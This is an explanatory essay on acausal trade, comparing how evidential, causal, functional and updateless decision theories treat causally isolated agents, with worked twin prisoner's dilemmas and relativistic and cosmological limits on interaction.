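# Which causal separations between agents rule out acausal interaction?

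## What it means for two agents to be isolated

Two agents are causally isolated when nothing either one does physically affects the other. Great distance can isolate them, and so can the order of events in time. Philosophers also discuss stranger cases, such as agents in different branches of a quantum multiverse, or an agent who does not exist but might have. Isolated agents cannot bargain by exchanging messages, goods or threats, but since the 1980s some writers on decision theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose) have argued that they may still cooperate if each agent's choice is evidence about the other's. They call such cooperation acausal trade. Whether a given separation prevents it depends on what the separation cuts off.

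### Two copies, far apart

The usual illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the players are two copies of one deterministic computer program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Each copy wants money only for itself. Their makers place them far apart and give them the same inputs. Each copy then either sends $1,000,000 to the other (cooperates) or takes $1,000 for itself (defects).

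The two copies are so far apart that light cannot travel between them before both have chosen. For example, if they are one light-hour apart, start at the same time and each have ten minutes to decide, both will have decided long before either can learn of the other's decision.

| | The other copy sends | The other copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| This copy sends | $1,000,000 each | Nothing for this copy, $1,001,000 for the other |
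| This copy takes | $1,001,000 for this copy, nothing for the other | $1,000 each |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the same four payoffs for an agent and her psychological twin, who reason alike in separate rooms. In either column of the table, taking the money leaves a copy $1,000 better off than sending it, which is the whole argument for taking. But the program is deterministic and the inputs are identical, so both copies will do the same thing, and the two outcomes in which they differ cannot occur. What remains is a million each or a thousand each. A copy that set out to do the opposite of its twin would fail, because the twin would be attempting the same trick by the same steps. (Give each room a coin to toss and the guarantee lapses, since the inputs may then differ.)

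Decision theorists disagree about whether a copy should therefore send the money, but they can agree on the set-up, which is enough to show that "interaction" covers several different things.

### Four senses of "interaction"

Most often the word means causal influence, where what one agent does makes a physical difference to what happens to the other. Neither choice has this kind of influence on the other, because nothing that happens in one room can affect the other room for an hour. Each copy's choice does affect how rich the other ends up, since the million dollars eventually has to be transferred, but it can't affect the other's decision.

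Signalling is narrower than causal influence, because it means sending a chosen message by making a difference that the receiver can detect. Every signal needs causal influence, so a barrier that stops influence also stops signals. But much influence carries no signal. For example, a person who crosses a room in Lisbon disturbs the air in Madrid very slightly, and nobody in Madrid could learn anything from it. A barrier can therefore stop signals and still let influence through. The copies cannot signal to each other before they choose. If one of them writes a greeting on a whiteboard, the same greeting appears on the other's whiteboard, but the second copy learns nothing from it because it has just written the words itself.

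Events can also be correlated because an earlier event, their common cause, influenced both. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem as an example. It imagines a world where smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smokers therefore die of it far more often than non-smokers, but not smoking doesn't improve anyone's chances. A scan for the lesion would screen off the correlation, because once someone knows whether she has the lesion, her smoking is no further evidence about whether she will get the cancer.

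The remaining sense is acausal dependence, in which one agent's choice is evidence about another's, or logically tied to it, without causing it. *Functional Decision Theory* compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one displays 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will display 7336 for the same sum, even if their designs differ, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from causal dependence and from merely statistical correlation, as in the smoking lesion problem. Subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. If a cosmic ray might disrupt one of the circuits, each display is weaker evidence about the other, but still useful.

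The twins, like the lesion case, involve a common cause, here the act of copying, but the twins' choices could match without one. Calculators built by two civilisations that had never been in contact would still agree about the sum. Knowing the common cause also has a different effect in the two cases. Suppose that each copy receives a full printout of its own program before it chooses. The copy still does not know what the program will output today, because it is in the middle of working that out, so its choice remains evidence about its twin's. Only an observer with unlimited computing power could work out both choices from the printout and so learn nothing more about one copy's choice from the other's.

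Evidence and logical connection coincide for the copies, but two agents' choices can be evidence about each other without being logically connected. For example, two strangers may tend to choose alike merely because they had similar upbringings. That correlation matters in evidential decision theory, on which the best act is the one that would be the best news. In functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever the procedure runs, so the correlation doesn't matter unless the strangers also share the relevant procedure. Some disagreements about isolated agents are about which of the two relations should count.

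The twins' choices, then, have no causal influence on each other and no signal passes between them, but their acausal dependence is complete. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that this kind of cooperation requires only a second instance of the procedure that makes the decision, not a copy of the whole mind. Agents with different memories or differently coloured hats may still share that procedure.

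### From superrationality to acausal trade

In acausal trade, each agent serves the other's goals because it expects the other to do likewise, though neither can affect the other. Dependence alone is not trade, since the calculators agree but exchange nothing. The idea of building cooperation on dependence goes back to Douglas Hofstadter's June 1983 column in *Scientific American*. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) recounts how he asked twenty friends to each send him a single letter, C or D, as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, both players would get $3 if they both chose C and $1 if they both chose D. If they chose differently, the player who chose D would get $5 and the other would get nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 in total if everyone chose C, and $19 if everyone chose D.

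Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to every player. A schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. A player who sees this is choosing between $57, the payoff if everyone cooperates, and $19, the payoff if everyone defects. In his view, the argument holds even when the others' answers already lie in sealed envelopes on the table, because the last player reasons the same way the others did. He called players superrational if they rely on one another's rationality, and on one another's relying on it, and so on without end. Fourny (2017) formalizes the rule in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*. In a game that looks the same to every player, each player considers only the outcomes in which all choose alike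 and picks the best of those.

Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat everything else as fixed. Some of the cooperators had their own reasons, and one had tossed a coin. The outcome is evidence against assuming that clever people who receive the same letter will reason alike, although Hofstadter partly blamed himself for not stressing in the letter how rational the players were. It does not bear on the claim that players who know they will reason alike should cooperate.

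Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, generalised the argument in his book *Good and Real* (2006). Clark (2006), reviewing the book, says it describes a "subjunctive means-end relation", a link between an act and a desired state of affairs that the act does not cause. Cooperating can then be a means to the other player's cooperation. In a later talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) added that people need not benefit from the same person they help. Someone's decision to help one stranger may mirror another stranger's decision to help them. He also said that he knew of no satisfactory treatment of how far the reasoning extends to people of limited rationality.

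The fullest early statement of "acausal trade" is a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, *Acausal trade* (2023), calls the idea a "speculative form of cooperation" and dates the LessWrong entry to March 2012. The LessWrong team credited Joshua Fox with most of the work when it reposted the text as *Gems from the Wiki* (2020). The LessWrong entry, *Acausal Trade* (Fox and colleagues, 2012), goes beyond both Hofstadter and Drescher. Its agents need not be alike or want the same things, and neither has to know that the other exists. Prediction plays the role that similarity played for the twins. An agent might predict the other by knowing its source code, by simulating it, or by inferring its behaviour solely from the fact that it is a capable optimiser with certain goals.

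Their toy example has two agents: T, which mainly needs time to achieve its goals, and S, which mainly needs space. In a universe with abundant space, T can do little for itself but a great deal for S, and S is in the opposite position in a universe with abundant time. Each does better on average by running the other's program in the universe that suits the other, as long as the other has the same policy. The example assumes unlimited computing power. It shows what a trade between dissimilar agents would consist of, but leaves open whether any real agent could identify its partner well enough to carry one out.

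### Ways of being out of reach

Fox and colleagues list several ways trading partners can be separated. The agents may not know where the other is, or something may prevent them from communicating with or affecting each other. One may live in the other's future. They may be outside each other's light cones, too far apart for a signal at the speed of light to connect them. They may inhabit separate parts of an Everett multiverse, the set of nearly independent branches into which a quantum state divides on Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics. The list ends with "impossible possible worlds", which they treat as a way of modelling probabilities.

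These separations differ in kind. An agent who does not know where another lives lacks information but is not isolated, since the two may still affect each other constantly, as strangers in one city do through rents and traffic. A wall or a ban on letters is a barrier, but someone may remove it, and it may block messages while letting other influences through. The other entries on the list concern the structure of space, time or reality, and no one can remove them.

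Causal separations also differ in direction and duration. Isolation is one-way when only one of the agents can affect the other, and mutual when neither can.

| Separation | What stands between the agents | Direction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing where the other is | Ignorance | None, taken by itself | Until they find out |
| Prevented from communicating or affecting | A removable barrier | One-way or mutual | While the barrier stands |
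| One in the other's future | The order of events | One-way: the later agent cannot affect the earlier | Permanent for the earlier events |
| Outside each other's light cones | Distance and the speed of light | Mutual | Temporary, unless the expansion of space keeps them apart |
| Separate Everett branches | The division of the quantum state | Mutual | Permanent for practical purposes |
| A merely possible world | One agent does not exist | Mutual | Permanent |

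How long two agents stay isolated matters. In *"Fully" Acausal Trade*, Armstrong (2019) contrasts playing a prisoner's dilemma against one's copy in the next room with playing it against a copy in another universe. The copies in adjoining rooms will interact after they decide, while those in different universes never will. Armstrong calls only the second case "fully" acausal trade, and notes that his method for breaking up acausal trade works between universes but not between rooms. A commenter replied that the underlying phenomenon is the same and only the circumstances differ.

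The commenter is right about the link between the copies' choices, which does not depend on whether they meet afterwards, but permanent isolation does limit what the copies can give each other. The twins are only temporarily isolated, because their million dollars must reach the other side, and permanently isolated agents can send nothing. Each can only bring about, in its own surroundings, something the other values, as T does when it runs S's program. Such a trade therefore needs agents who care about events they will never witness. Fox and colleagues consider this an ordinary trait, and mention people's concern for strangers in distant countries and for the long dead. The twins as described lack it, because they want only money for themselves. If they were in separate universes, their choices would match as perfectly as before, but neither would gain anything from the match.

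Acausal dependence and the opportunity to trade on it can therefore fail separately, but without dependence there is nothing to trade on. The twins show that dependence can survive a distance too great for light to cross in time. Their dependence is stipulated, however, because their makers built two identical programs and arranged identical inputs. Agents who merely happen to be far apart, or who live at different times or in different branches, have no such guarantee. The question for each separation on the list is whether it removes acausal dependence by itself, or whether dependence, where it is missing, is missing for some other reason.

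## How decision theories treat an agent you cannot affect

The twins' choices are sure to match, but whether this gives either copy a reason to send the money depends on how an agent should weigh facts it cannot influence. The main decision theories differ on this because they use different probabilities to calculate expected utility. They all recommend maximising expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a probability, adding up the products and picking the act with the highest total.

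### Two ways to weight an outcome

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome O given an act A:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(A, O)

U is the value of an outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An agent who follows this formula treats its own act as evidence about the world.

Causal decision theory (CDT) has several versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces them to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Lewis's 1981 version uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete statement of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The agent doesn't know which K is true, so it works out how well an act would do under each and averages the results.

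Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, writes the two theories' probabilities side by side:

EDT: P(O | A) = Σ P(K | A) × P(O | A, K)

CDT: P(O if A) = Σ P(K) × P(O | A, K)

Evidential and causal decision theory differ only in the weight they give to hypothesis K. An evidential agent revises its opinion about K based on the act it is considering, while a causal agent does not, because the act cannot make K true or false. For the twins, two hypotheses are enough, that the other copy will send regardless of what this one does, or that it will take regardless of what this one does.

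As Cavalcanti points out, CDT also relies on a further assumption. Once K is given, the act must carry no more information about any event outside its influence:

P(O | A, K) = P(O | K)

K screens off the act from such events, so their causal probability is the same whichever act the agent considers. In this sense, CDT treats an agent one cannot influence as a fixed background.

A causal decision theorist needs an account of which events lie outside an act's influence. Past events are the usual candidates. Cavalcanti notes that relativity would enlarge the region to everything outside the act's future light cone, which adds events too far away for light from the act to reach in time. Genetics can also place events outside an act's influence. It gives good reason to disregard the possibility that a person's choice changes her genes, even though relativity doesn't forbid it. Whatever the source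 of the boundary, the causal decision theorist has to draw it consistently from one problem to the next.

For CDT, it makes no difference what kind of separation prevents one agent from affecting another. An agent cannot influence the choices of a copy one light-hour away, a dead ancestor or an inhabitant of another Everett branch, so it assigns each of those choices a single probability and keeps it fixed whichever action it considers. Agents who live later are the exception, because an earlier agent can causally affect them.

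### The twins in numbers

Let p be the probability that the other copy sends the million if this copy sends, and q the probability that it sends if this copy takes the $1,000. If a dollar counts as one unit of value, EDT gives:

EU(send) = 1,000,000p

EU(take) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Sending is the better choice whenever p − q is greater than 0.001. For exact copies, p is 1 and q is 0, so the difference is far above that threshold. A much looser resemblance would also be enough.

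| Chance the other sends if this copy sends | Chance the other sends if this copy takes | EDT value of sending | EDT value of taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 50.5% | 49.5% | $505,000 | $496,000 |
| 50.05% | 49.95% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The threshold equals what an agent gains by defecting divided by what the other's cooperation is worth to it. It is low here because the first amount is $1,000 and the second is $1,000,000. If the other copy could send only $2,000, p − q would have to exceed one half, and two people who think only somewhat alike would have no evidential reason to cooperate.

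A causal agent replaces both p and q with a single probability, r, that the other copy will send. Sending is then worth $1,000,000r and taking is worth $1,000,000r + $1,000. Taking is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of r, so the agent defects even if it is certain that the other copy will send.

The causal agent believes that twins choose alike and that those who send end up richer, but it doesn't use these beliefs when it calculates the value of its options. Cavalcanti describes this as having two sets of probabilities, one for what the agent believes and another for deciding what to do. Suppose a causal agent is 99% sure its twin will take. It values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000, yet it also believes that if it sends, it will certainly receive a million. Watching a thousand pairs of twins wouldn't change its mind, because it already expected them to match and its account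 of the causes already explains why.

An evidentialist thinks it is a mistake to value an act at $10,000 when $1 million is certain to follow it. The causalist replies that the $1 million measures how good the news of the act would be, while the calculation is meant to measure what the act contributes.

### The causalist's case

The argument for taking is that this copy does not control the other's choice, and taking pays $1,000 more whatever the other chooses. Taking therefore dominates, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world, and it seems irrational to reject a dominant act.

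But dominance reasoning works only if the state of the world is independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that he shouldn't study for an exam, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He mistakenly treats passing as settled, when studying makes it more likely. Everyone in the debate accepts the independence condition, but they disagree about whether the independence must be causal or probabilistic. The twin's choice is causally independent of this copy's choice, but not probabilistically independent of it.

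Causalists support their answer with cases in which acting on a mere correlation looks foolish, such as the smoking lesion problem. In Cavalcanti's version, adapted from Huw Price, a gene replaces the lesion. Fred enjoys smoking and thinks his chance of cancer is 20% if he smokes and 2% if he doesn't.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Fred smokes | −99 | 1 |
| Fred abstains | −100 | 0 |

EDT gives smoking a value of 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19 and abstaining a value of 0.02 × (−100) = −2, so it appears to recommend that Fred give up a harmless pleasure. CDT recommends smoking because, whether or not Fred has the gene, smoking doesn't change his chance of cancer and leaves him one unit better off. Most people agree with CDT here. The causalist then argues that sending money to one's twin is like refusing to smoke, because each is a sign of something good that it does not cause.

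The usual rejoinder is that agents who cooperate get rich. Lewis answered this point for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people according to a forecast of their choice, by saying that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that somebody can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, even the theory that one should pick the alphabetically first act. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to what people will do, not to how they decide. Lewis's reply is weaker still for the twins, because no third party has set aside a prize for irrational agents. Each copy's million comes from another agent who faces the same problem and has reasoned about it in the same way.

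Causalists can concede that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to cooperate before the problem arises and still maintain that the cooperative act itself is irrational. Newer defences of CDT appeal to its general features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bacon (2022), who argues that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, and Nielsen (2024), who argues that only CDT respects the value of information. These arguments give a reason to prefer CDT, but an evidentialist can still ask why an agent should use it when every pair of twins who do so ends up with $1,000 each.

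### What an agent knows about its own inclinations

Evidentialists have a reply to the smoking case that leaves their formula alone. Terry Horgan argued in 1981 that Fred already has the bad news before he decides. If the gene works by making people want to smoke, Fred can tell that he wants to, and among people with that desire the ones who go on to smoke are no likelier to have the gene than the ones who abstain:

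P(cancer | smokes, wants to) = P(cancer | abstains, wants to)

Once Fred takes his desire into account, smoking is worth one unit more than not smoking under EDT as well. This is the tickle defence, named after the felt urge, or "tickle", that is evidence of the gene.

The defence works only if the gene acts through something that Fred can notice. Horgan considered a gene that instead makes people choose to smoke when they face this very decision, and he granted that the defence would then fail. He also thought that in that case Fred ought to give up smoking, even though doing so wouldn't cause him to lack the gene.

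The tickle defence may prove too much if it is applied without limit. If self-knowledge screened off every correlation that an act does not cause, EDT would agree with CDT in every case, and evidential agents would defect against their twins too. Yudkowsky and Soares note that versions of EDT built on the tickle defence do agree with CDT on Newcomb's problem.

Unlike Fred, the twins still have something to learn from their choices. A copy that notices itself leaning towards sending is in much the same position as one that has read a printout of its own program. It hasn't finished deliberating, so its conclusion will still be evidence about its twin, whereas a gene doesn't deliberate at all. The copy's choice would stop being informative only if the copy already knew what it was going to do. EDT would then face another difficulty, because probabilities conditional on an act that is certain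 not to happen are undefined.

The case for acausal interaction is weaker between agents who merely resemble each other than between exact copies. Much of the correlation between similar agents may come from shared tastes, training or temperament. An agent who already knows these things about itself may find that its choice adds little evidence about the other's choice, so p − q could fall below the threshold even though the two often act alike.

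Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to doubt the analogy with smoking, based on the causalist's own standards. A causal agent would refuse a device that bound it to abstain from smoking, since the device would not affect the gene. But it would accept a device that bound its program to send the money, if the device were fitted before anyone copied the program, because fitting it would cause both copies to send. So CDT treats the two cases differently, provided that the agent faces them early enough. The causalist can answer that this opportunity has gone by the time the twins choose.

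### Choosing the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to keep the causalist's verdict on smoking and the evidentialist's verdict on the twins. Yudkowsky and Soares define it with a tool from Judea Pearl's work on causation, the *do* operator. To evaluate an act, an agent takes its model of the world, sets one variable to a chosen value, and recalculates only the variables that lie downstream of it. The theories differ in which variable the agent sets, with x standing for what the agent has observed:

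CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(U | do(my act = a), x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(my procedure's output on x = a))

When a causal agent compares its options, it varies its own act and holds its twin's fixed. An FDT agent varies the output of the procedure they both run, so both acts change together, and sending is worth $1,000,000 against $1,000 for taking. Fred's gene doesn't run his decision procedure or any model of it, so varying the output doesn't change his chance of cancer. He therefore smokes, and FDT doesn't need the tickle defence to reach that result.

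Updateless decision theory (UDT), associated with Wei Dai, applies the same idea to policies. A policy, π, specifies an act for every observation the agent might make, and the agent evaluates whole policies from the standpoint it had before it observed anything:

UDT: choose the policy π that maximises E(U | do(my policy = π))

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer to formulate FDT in terms of policies, although the choice does not affect the cases in their paper.

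FDT and UDT also differ from EDT when an agent has already learned what its partner did. Suppose someone helps a stranger because she correctly predicts that the stranger will repay her with money. If the stranger is an EDT agent, it keeps its money once it has been helped, as a CDT agent would, because repaying is no longer evidence of anything it wants. An FDT agent pays, because her prediction depended on what its decision procedure does in this situation. Most isolated agents never observe one another, so they seldom face this kind of case. For them, the theories differ mainly over correlations that involve no shared decision procedure.

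FDT is harder to apply than EDT to isolated agents. EDT needs only a probability, whereas FDT needs a map of logical dependence, which shows what else would change if a procedure gave a different output. That output is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to reason about what would follow from something that may be impossible, much as if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows how to construct such a map from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The map is obvious for exact copies, but FDT gives no definite advice for two civilisations that developed separately until somebody can say which parts of their reasoning count as the same function.

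### Reaching cooperation from the causal side

Some philosophers have tried to derive cooperative choices from CDT itself. One attempt starts from an agent's uncertainty about who they are. Cavalcanti mentions a 2005 argument of this kind by Scott Aaronson, in which a predictor forecasts people's choices by simulating them in detail. Anyone facing the predictor's problem might then be the simulation, whose choice causes the prediction, and so might have a causal reason to choose as the predictor wants.

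The twins show how much this depends on what the agents care about. Suppose neither copy knows whether it is the original or the duplicate, and each wants money only for itself. Their uncertainty doesn't change what a causal agent does, because taking earns either copy $1,000 more than sending, whatever the other does. Now suppose both care only about the original's wealth. Each copy has a one-half chance of being the original, in which case sending costs the original $1,000, and a one-half chance of being the duplicate, in which case sending gives the original $1,000,000. Sending gains the original $499,500 on average, so a causal agent sends.

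That argument depends on the duplicate caring about the original. The duplicate's money also has to reach the original eventually, so if the two were isolated forever, a causal agent's uncertainty about which one it is would give it no reason to cooperate. The argument also does not apply to agents who can tell themselves apart, for example because one has a red hat and the other a blue one.

Wolfgang Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) defends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem on causal grounds. In its "reflexive" model, the agent represents its own act as an effect of its decision situation, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions at the time. If that situation causes both the act and the prediction, a causal theorist can explain the match between them causally. Yudkowsky and Soares count Spohn's paper among the forerunners of FDT.

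The twins are a harder test of this approach because each copy faces its own decision and neither causes the other's choice. Their common cause is the program before it was copied. A causal agent could use that fact only if it were choosing at that earlier time, as with the binding device. The approach is therefore most useful to agents who share an origin and can settle their dispositions before they separate. Agents who reason alike but share no history have no earlier moment at which one decision could shape them both.

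### A wager for the undecided

Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem, in which CDT and its rivals recommend different choices. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 respondents, 31% favoured CDT's answer and 21% favoured that of evidential decision theory. Another 23.5% said they didn't know the problem well enough, and 13.3% were undecided.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that uncertainty between CDT and EDT favours EDT, at least for altruists. It claims that an agent who is unsure which theory is right should hedge, weighing how likely each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. Agents elsewhere whose choices correlate with hers raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.

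Their example is a Newcomb problem with a cure for a fatal disease in place of money. An agent may take a sealed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds one dose. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in the sealed box if she expected the agent to leave the open one, and left it empty otherwise. Under EDT, taking the sealed box alone saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both always saves one more life. If the agent gives EDT a credence of only 1%, taking both is better when each theory's stakes are weighted by credence, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times larger for the two options to tie.

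MacAskill and colleagues then add other people, far away or in the future, who face similar choices. If the agent's leaving the open box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 such people are enough to tip the balance toward leaving it. For comparison, they cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. They say the argument works equally well for someone undecided between CDT and FDT.

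The case for hedging between decision theories rests partly on intuition. Suppose a book revealing the true decision theory cost $5. If an agent ought to do whatever the true theory recommends, she should never buy the book, because whichever theory is true, she should make the choice it recommends at once and save the $5. But when lives are at stake, refusing to spend $5 to find out seems reckless.

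They also discuss several objections and concede that some remain open:

- An agent who is unsure which decision theory is right should also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.
- The comparison of stakes requires a common scale, and a critic might say that theirs favours EDT from the start. They reply with an evil twin who gives half as much money to a harmful cause whenever the agent gives to a good one. His existence halves the stakes for EDT, from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's stay at $10,000.
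- Some distant agents may tend to do the opposite of what the agent does. If they outnumber the others, EDT itself recommends taking both boxes. The argument assumes that they do not, on the ground that nobody has special reason to think herself unusual.
- In an infinite universe with infinitely many correlated agents, any credence in EDT above zero is enough, however small. MacAskill and colleagues reach this result with a rule that compares ever larger regions around the agent. The rule conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

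In an infinite universe, hedging lets a theory that an agent regards as almost certainly false decide nearly everything for her, which is also a reason to be wary of the hedging premise. Even if hedging is right, distant correlated agents do not raise the stakes for a selfish agent, because she gains nothing from doses that strangers receive. The wager also requires the one-point correlation to hold given everything the agent knows about herself. If she can already predict from her own character and training how similar people tend to choose, her decision may shift the odds for each of them by far less than one point, and the wager would need correspondingly more of them.

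## Agents outside each other's light cones

The twins choose at the same moment in rooms a light-hour apart, too far for either choice to influence the other. Physicists describe such events as spacelike separated, meaning that the distance between them is greater than light could cover in the time between them:

distance > c × elapsed time

An event's future light cone contains every event that a signal from it could reach at the speed of light or slower. Its past light cone contains every event from which such a signal could have reached it. Two events are spacelike separated if neither lies in the other's past or future light cone.

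Because an agent persists over time, two agents may make spacelike separated choices even though some later part of one agent's life lies within reach of the other's. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) points out that in the flat, unexpanding spacetime of special relativity, the future light cones of any two events eventually overlap, and so do their past light cones. However far apart the two choices are, some earlier event could have influenced both, and their consequences can meet later.

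### Two stations

Suppose that stations A and B are 4 light-years apart and at rest relative to each other. The crew of A decides in year 0 whether to cooperate, and the crew of B decides in year 1. News of A's choice cannot reach B before year 4, and news of B's choice cannot reach A before year 5, so neither choice can influence the other.

A ship waiting between the stations, 2.5 light-years from A, could learn of both choices in the middle of year 2. By year 5 each crew knows what the other did, and they can then compare results and pay or punish each other. A causal decision theorist at A may therefore cooperate for an ordinary causal reason, because A's choice in year 0 affects how B's crew treats A from year 4 onwards.

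That ordinary reason weakens with distance, but the match between two identical programs does not. Suppose the stations send each other supplies every year at almost the speed of light, and A's crew stops sending. B's crew notices in year 4 and stops as well, but supplies already on their way keep reaching A until about year 8. At 4,000 light-years, a crew that cheats could keep receiving supplies for 8,000 years without sending any.

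### Which crew chose first?

By the stations' own clocks, A's crew chose a year before B's. Other observers disagree. According to special relativity, an observer travelling from A towards B at speed v finds that the time between the choices is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where t is the time between the choices by the stations' clocks (1 year) and x is the distance between the stations (4 light-years). With v as a fraction of the speed of light, the top line becomes 1 − 4v. It is zero at a quarter of the speed of light and negative at any higher speed.

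| Observer's motion | Time from A's choice to B's | Distance between the choices | Who chose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c from B towards A | 3.46 years | 5.20 light-years | A |
| At rest with the stations | 1 year | 4 light-years | A |
| 0.25c from A towards B | 0 | 3.87 light-years | Neither |
| 0.5c from A towards B | −1.15 years | 4.04 light-years | B |

All four observers agree that the choices are spacelike separated, because in every row the distance is greater than light could cover in the time. If B's crew had waited five years instead of one, the top line would be 5 − 4v, which is positive at every speed below that of light, so all observers would agree that A's crew chose first. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only when neither event could have influenced the other.

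So whether A's crew has "already chosen" when B's crew decides depends on the observer. If the right choice for B depended on whether A's crew had already chosen, two advisers flying past B in different directions at the moment of decision could give opposite advice. Each would be correct by her own clock, and nothing B's crew could detect would favour either of them.

Causal decision theory's argument still holds here, because it needs only causal independence, on which all observers agree. But it loses some intuitive support. In Newcomb's problem, much of the appeal of taking both boxes comes from the thought that the predictor has already acted. Neither crew can think this about the other, because there is no observer-independent fact about which crew acted first.

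Spacelike separation also prevents one kind of mismatch between copies, because no signal of A's choice can reach B before B chooses. If a lamp in B's control room lit up when A's crew had chosen, B would have an input that A lacked, and two copies of one program might reason differently. Without such a signal, B's crew can only work out from a timetable that, by the stations' clocks, A's crew must have chosen by now.

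### Trading before a meeting, or without one

In terms of light cones, a trade is "fully" acausal in Armstrong's sense if the two agents' futures never overlap. The trade between the two stations is not fully acausal, and neither is any trade in flat spacetime, because any two future light cones there eventually overlap, however far apart the agents are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the commenter who doubted that the mechanism differs, preferred to call trade between agents who will meet later "pre-causal acausal trade", and called his objection a minor quibble about terms. But a later meeting gives the agents another reason to cooperate. If both crews cooperated, an observer could not tell whether they did so because they reason alike or because each wanted to be on good terms with the other in year 5.

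Sometimes agents who cannot yet interact act only because they expect to meet later. *Acausal Now*, a post about bargaining with aliens, imagines people who expect to meet aliens one day but cannot yet contact them. They build giant cubes, which they predict the aliens will value, and sell "impact certificates", tradable claims to the credit for a good deed. The price today depends on what buyers think the aliens will eventually pay. The post calls this a "retrocausal" bargain, as distinct from an acausal one. Nothing travels back in time, because the builders act on a forecast and the payment comes later, so a causal decision theorist could take part. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* uses "acausal" in the same strict sense, counting a trade as acausal only if no information or influence passes between the parties, directly or indirectly.

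### Horizons in an expanding universe

Agents can become permanently isolated because space is expanding. In the standard cosmological model, a constant "dark energy" makes the expansion speed up, and according to Ord, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds some galaxies together, while all the others drift apart.

Cosmologists often measure distance on a grid that stretches with space and matches ordinary distance today. Once distances double every 12 billion years, light crosses only half as much of this grid in each doubling period as in the one before. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, so a ray of light that travels for ever still passes only a limited number of galaxies. *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* gives the general condition. In a universe that expands for ever, an event horizon exists if and only if the integral

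∫ dt / a(t), from any time t₀ to infinity,

is finite, where a(t) is the size of the grid at time t relative to today. Multiplied by c, the integral is the grid distance that light leaving at t₀ will ever cover.

A signal or ship that leaves Earth now can never reach anything that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. The observable universe, from which signals have already reached Earth, extends to 46.4 billion light-years. Light from its edge set out just after the Big Bang, when everything was far closer together. The two radii add up to 62.9 billion light-years, the greatest grid distance light can ever cover if it starts at the Big Bang.

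| Distance from Earth today (billion light-years) | What is possible up to that distance |
|---|---|
| 8.2 | A traveller at almost the speed of light could go there and come back |
| 16.5 | Something sent from Earth now could arrive |
| 33.0 | Something sent from Earth now could meet something sent from there now |
| 46.4 | Signals from there have already reached Earth |
| 62.9 | Signals from there will reach Earth at some time |
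| 79.4 | Signals from there could reach travellers from Earth |
| 109.3 | Some event that has affected Earth could also affect that place at some time |
| 125.8 | Some event at some time could be linked to both places |

Armstrong's distinction depends on the limit at 33.0 billion light-years. People on Earth and a civilisation 25 billion light-years away can do nothing from now on that would affect each other's homes. But both could send ships to a galaxy halfway between them, where the crews could meet, exchange goods and retaliate for past wrongs. Beyond 33.0 billion light-years, even such a meeting is impossible, so any trade between the two civilisations as they are now would be "fully" acausal.

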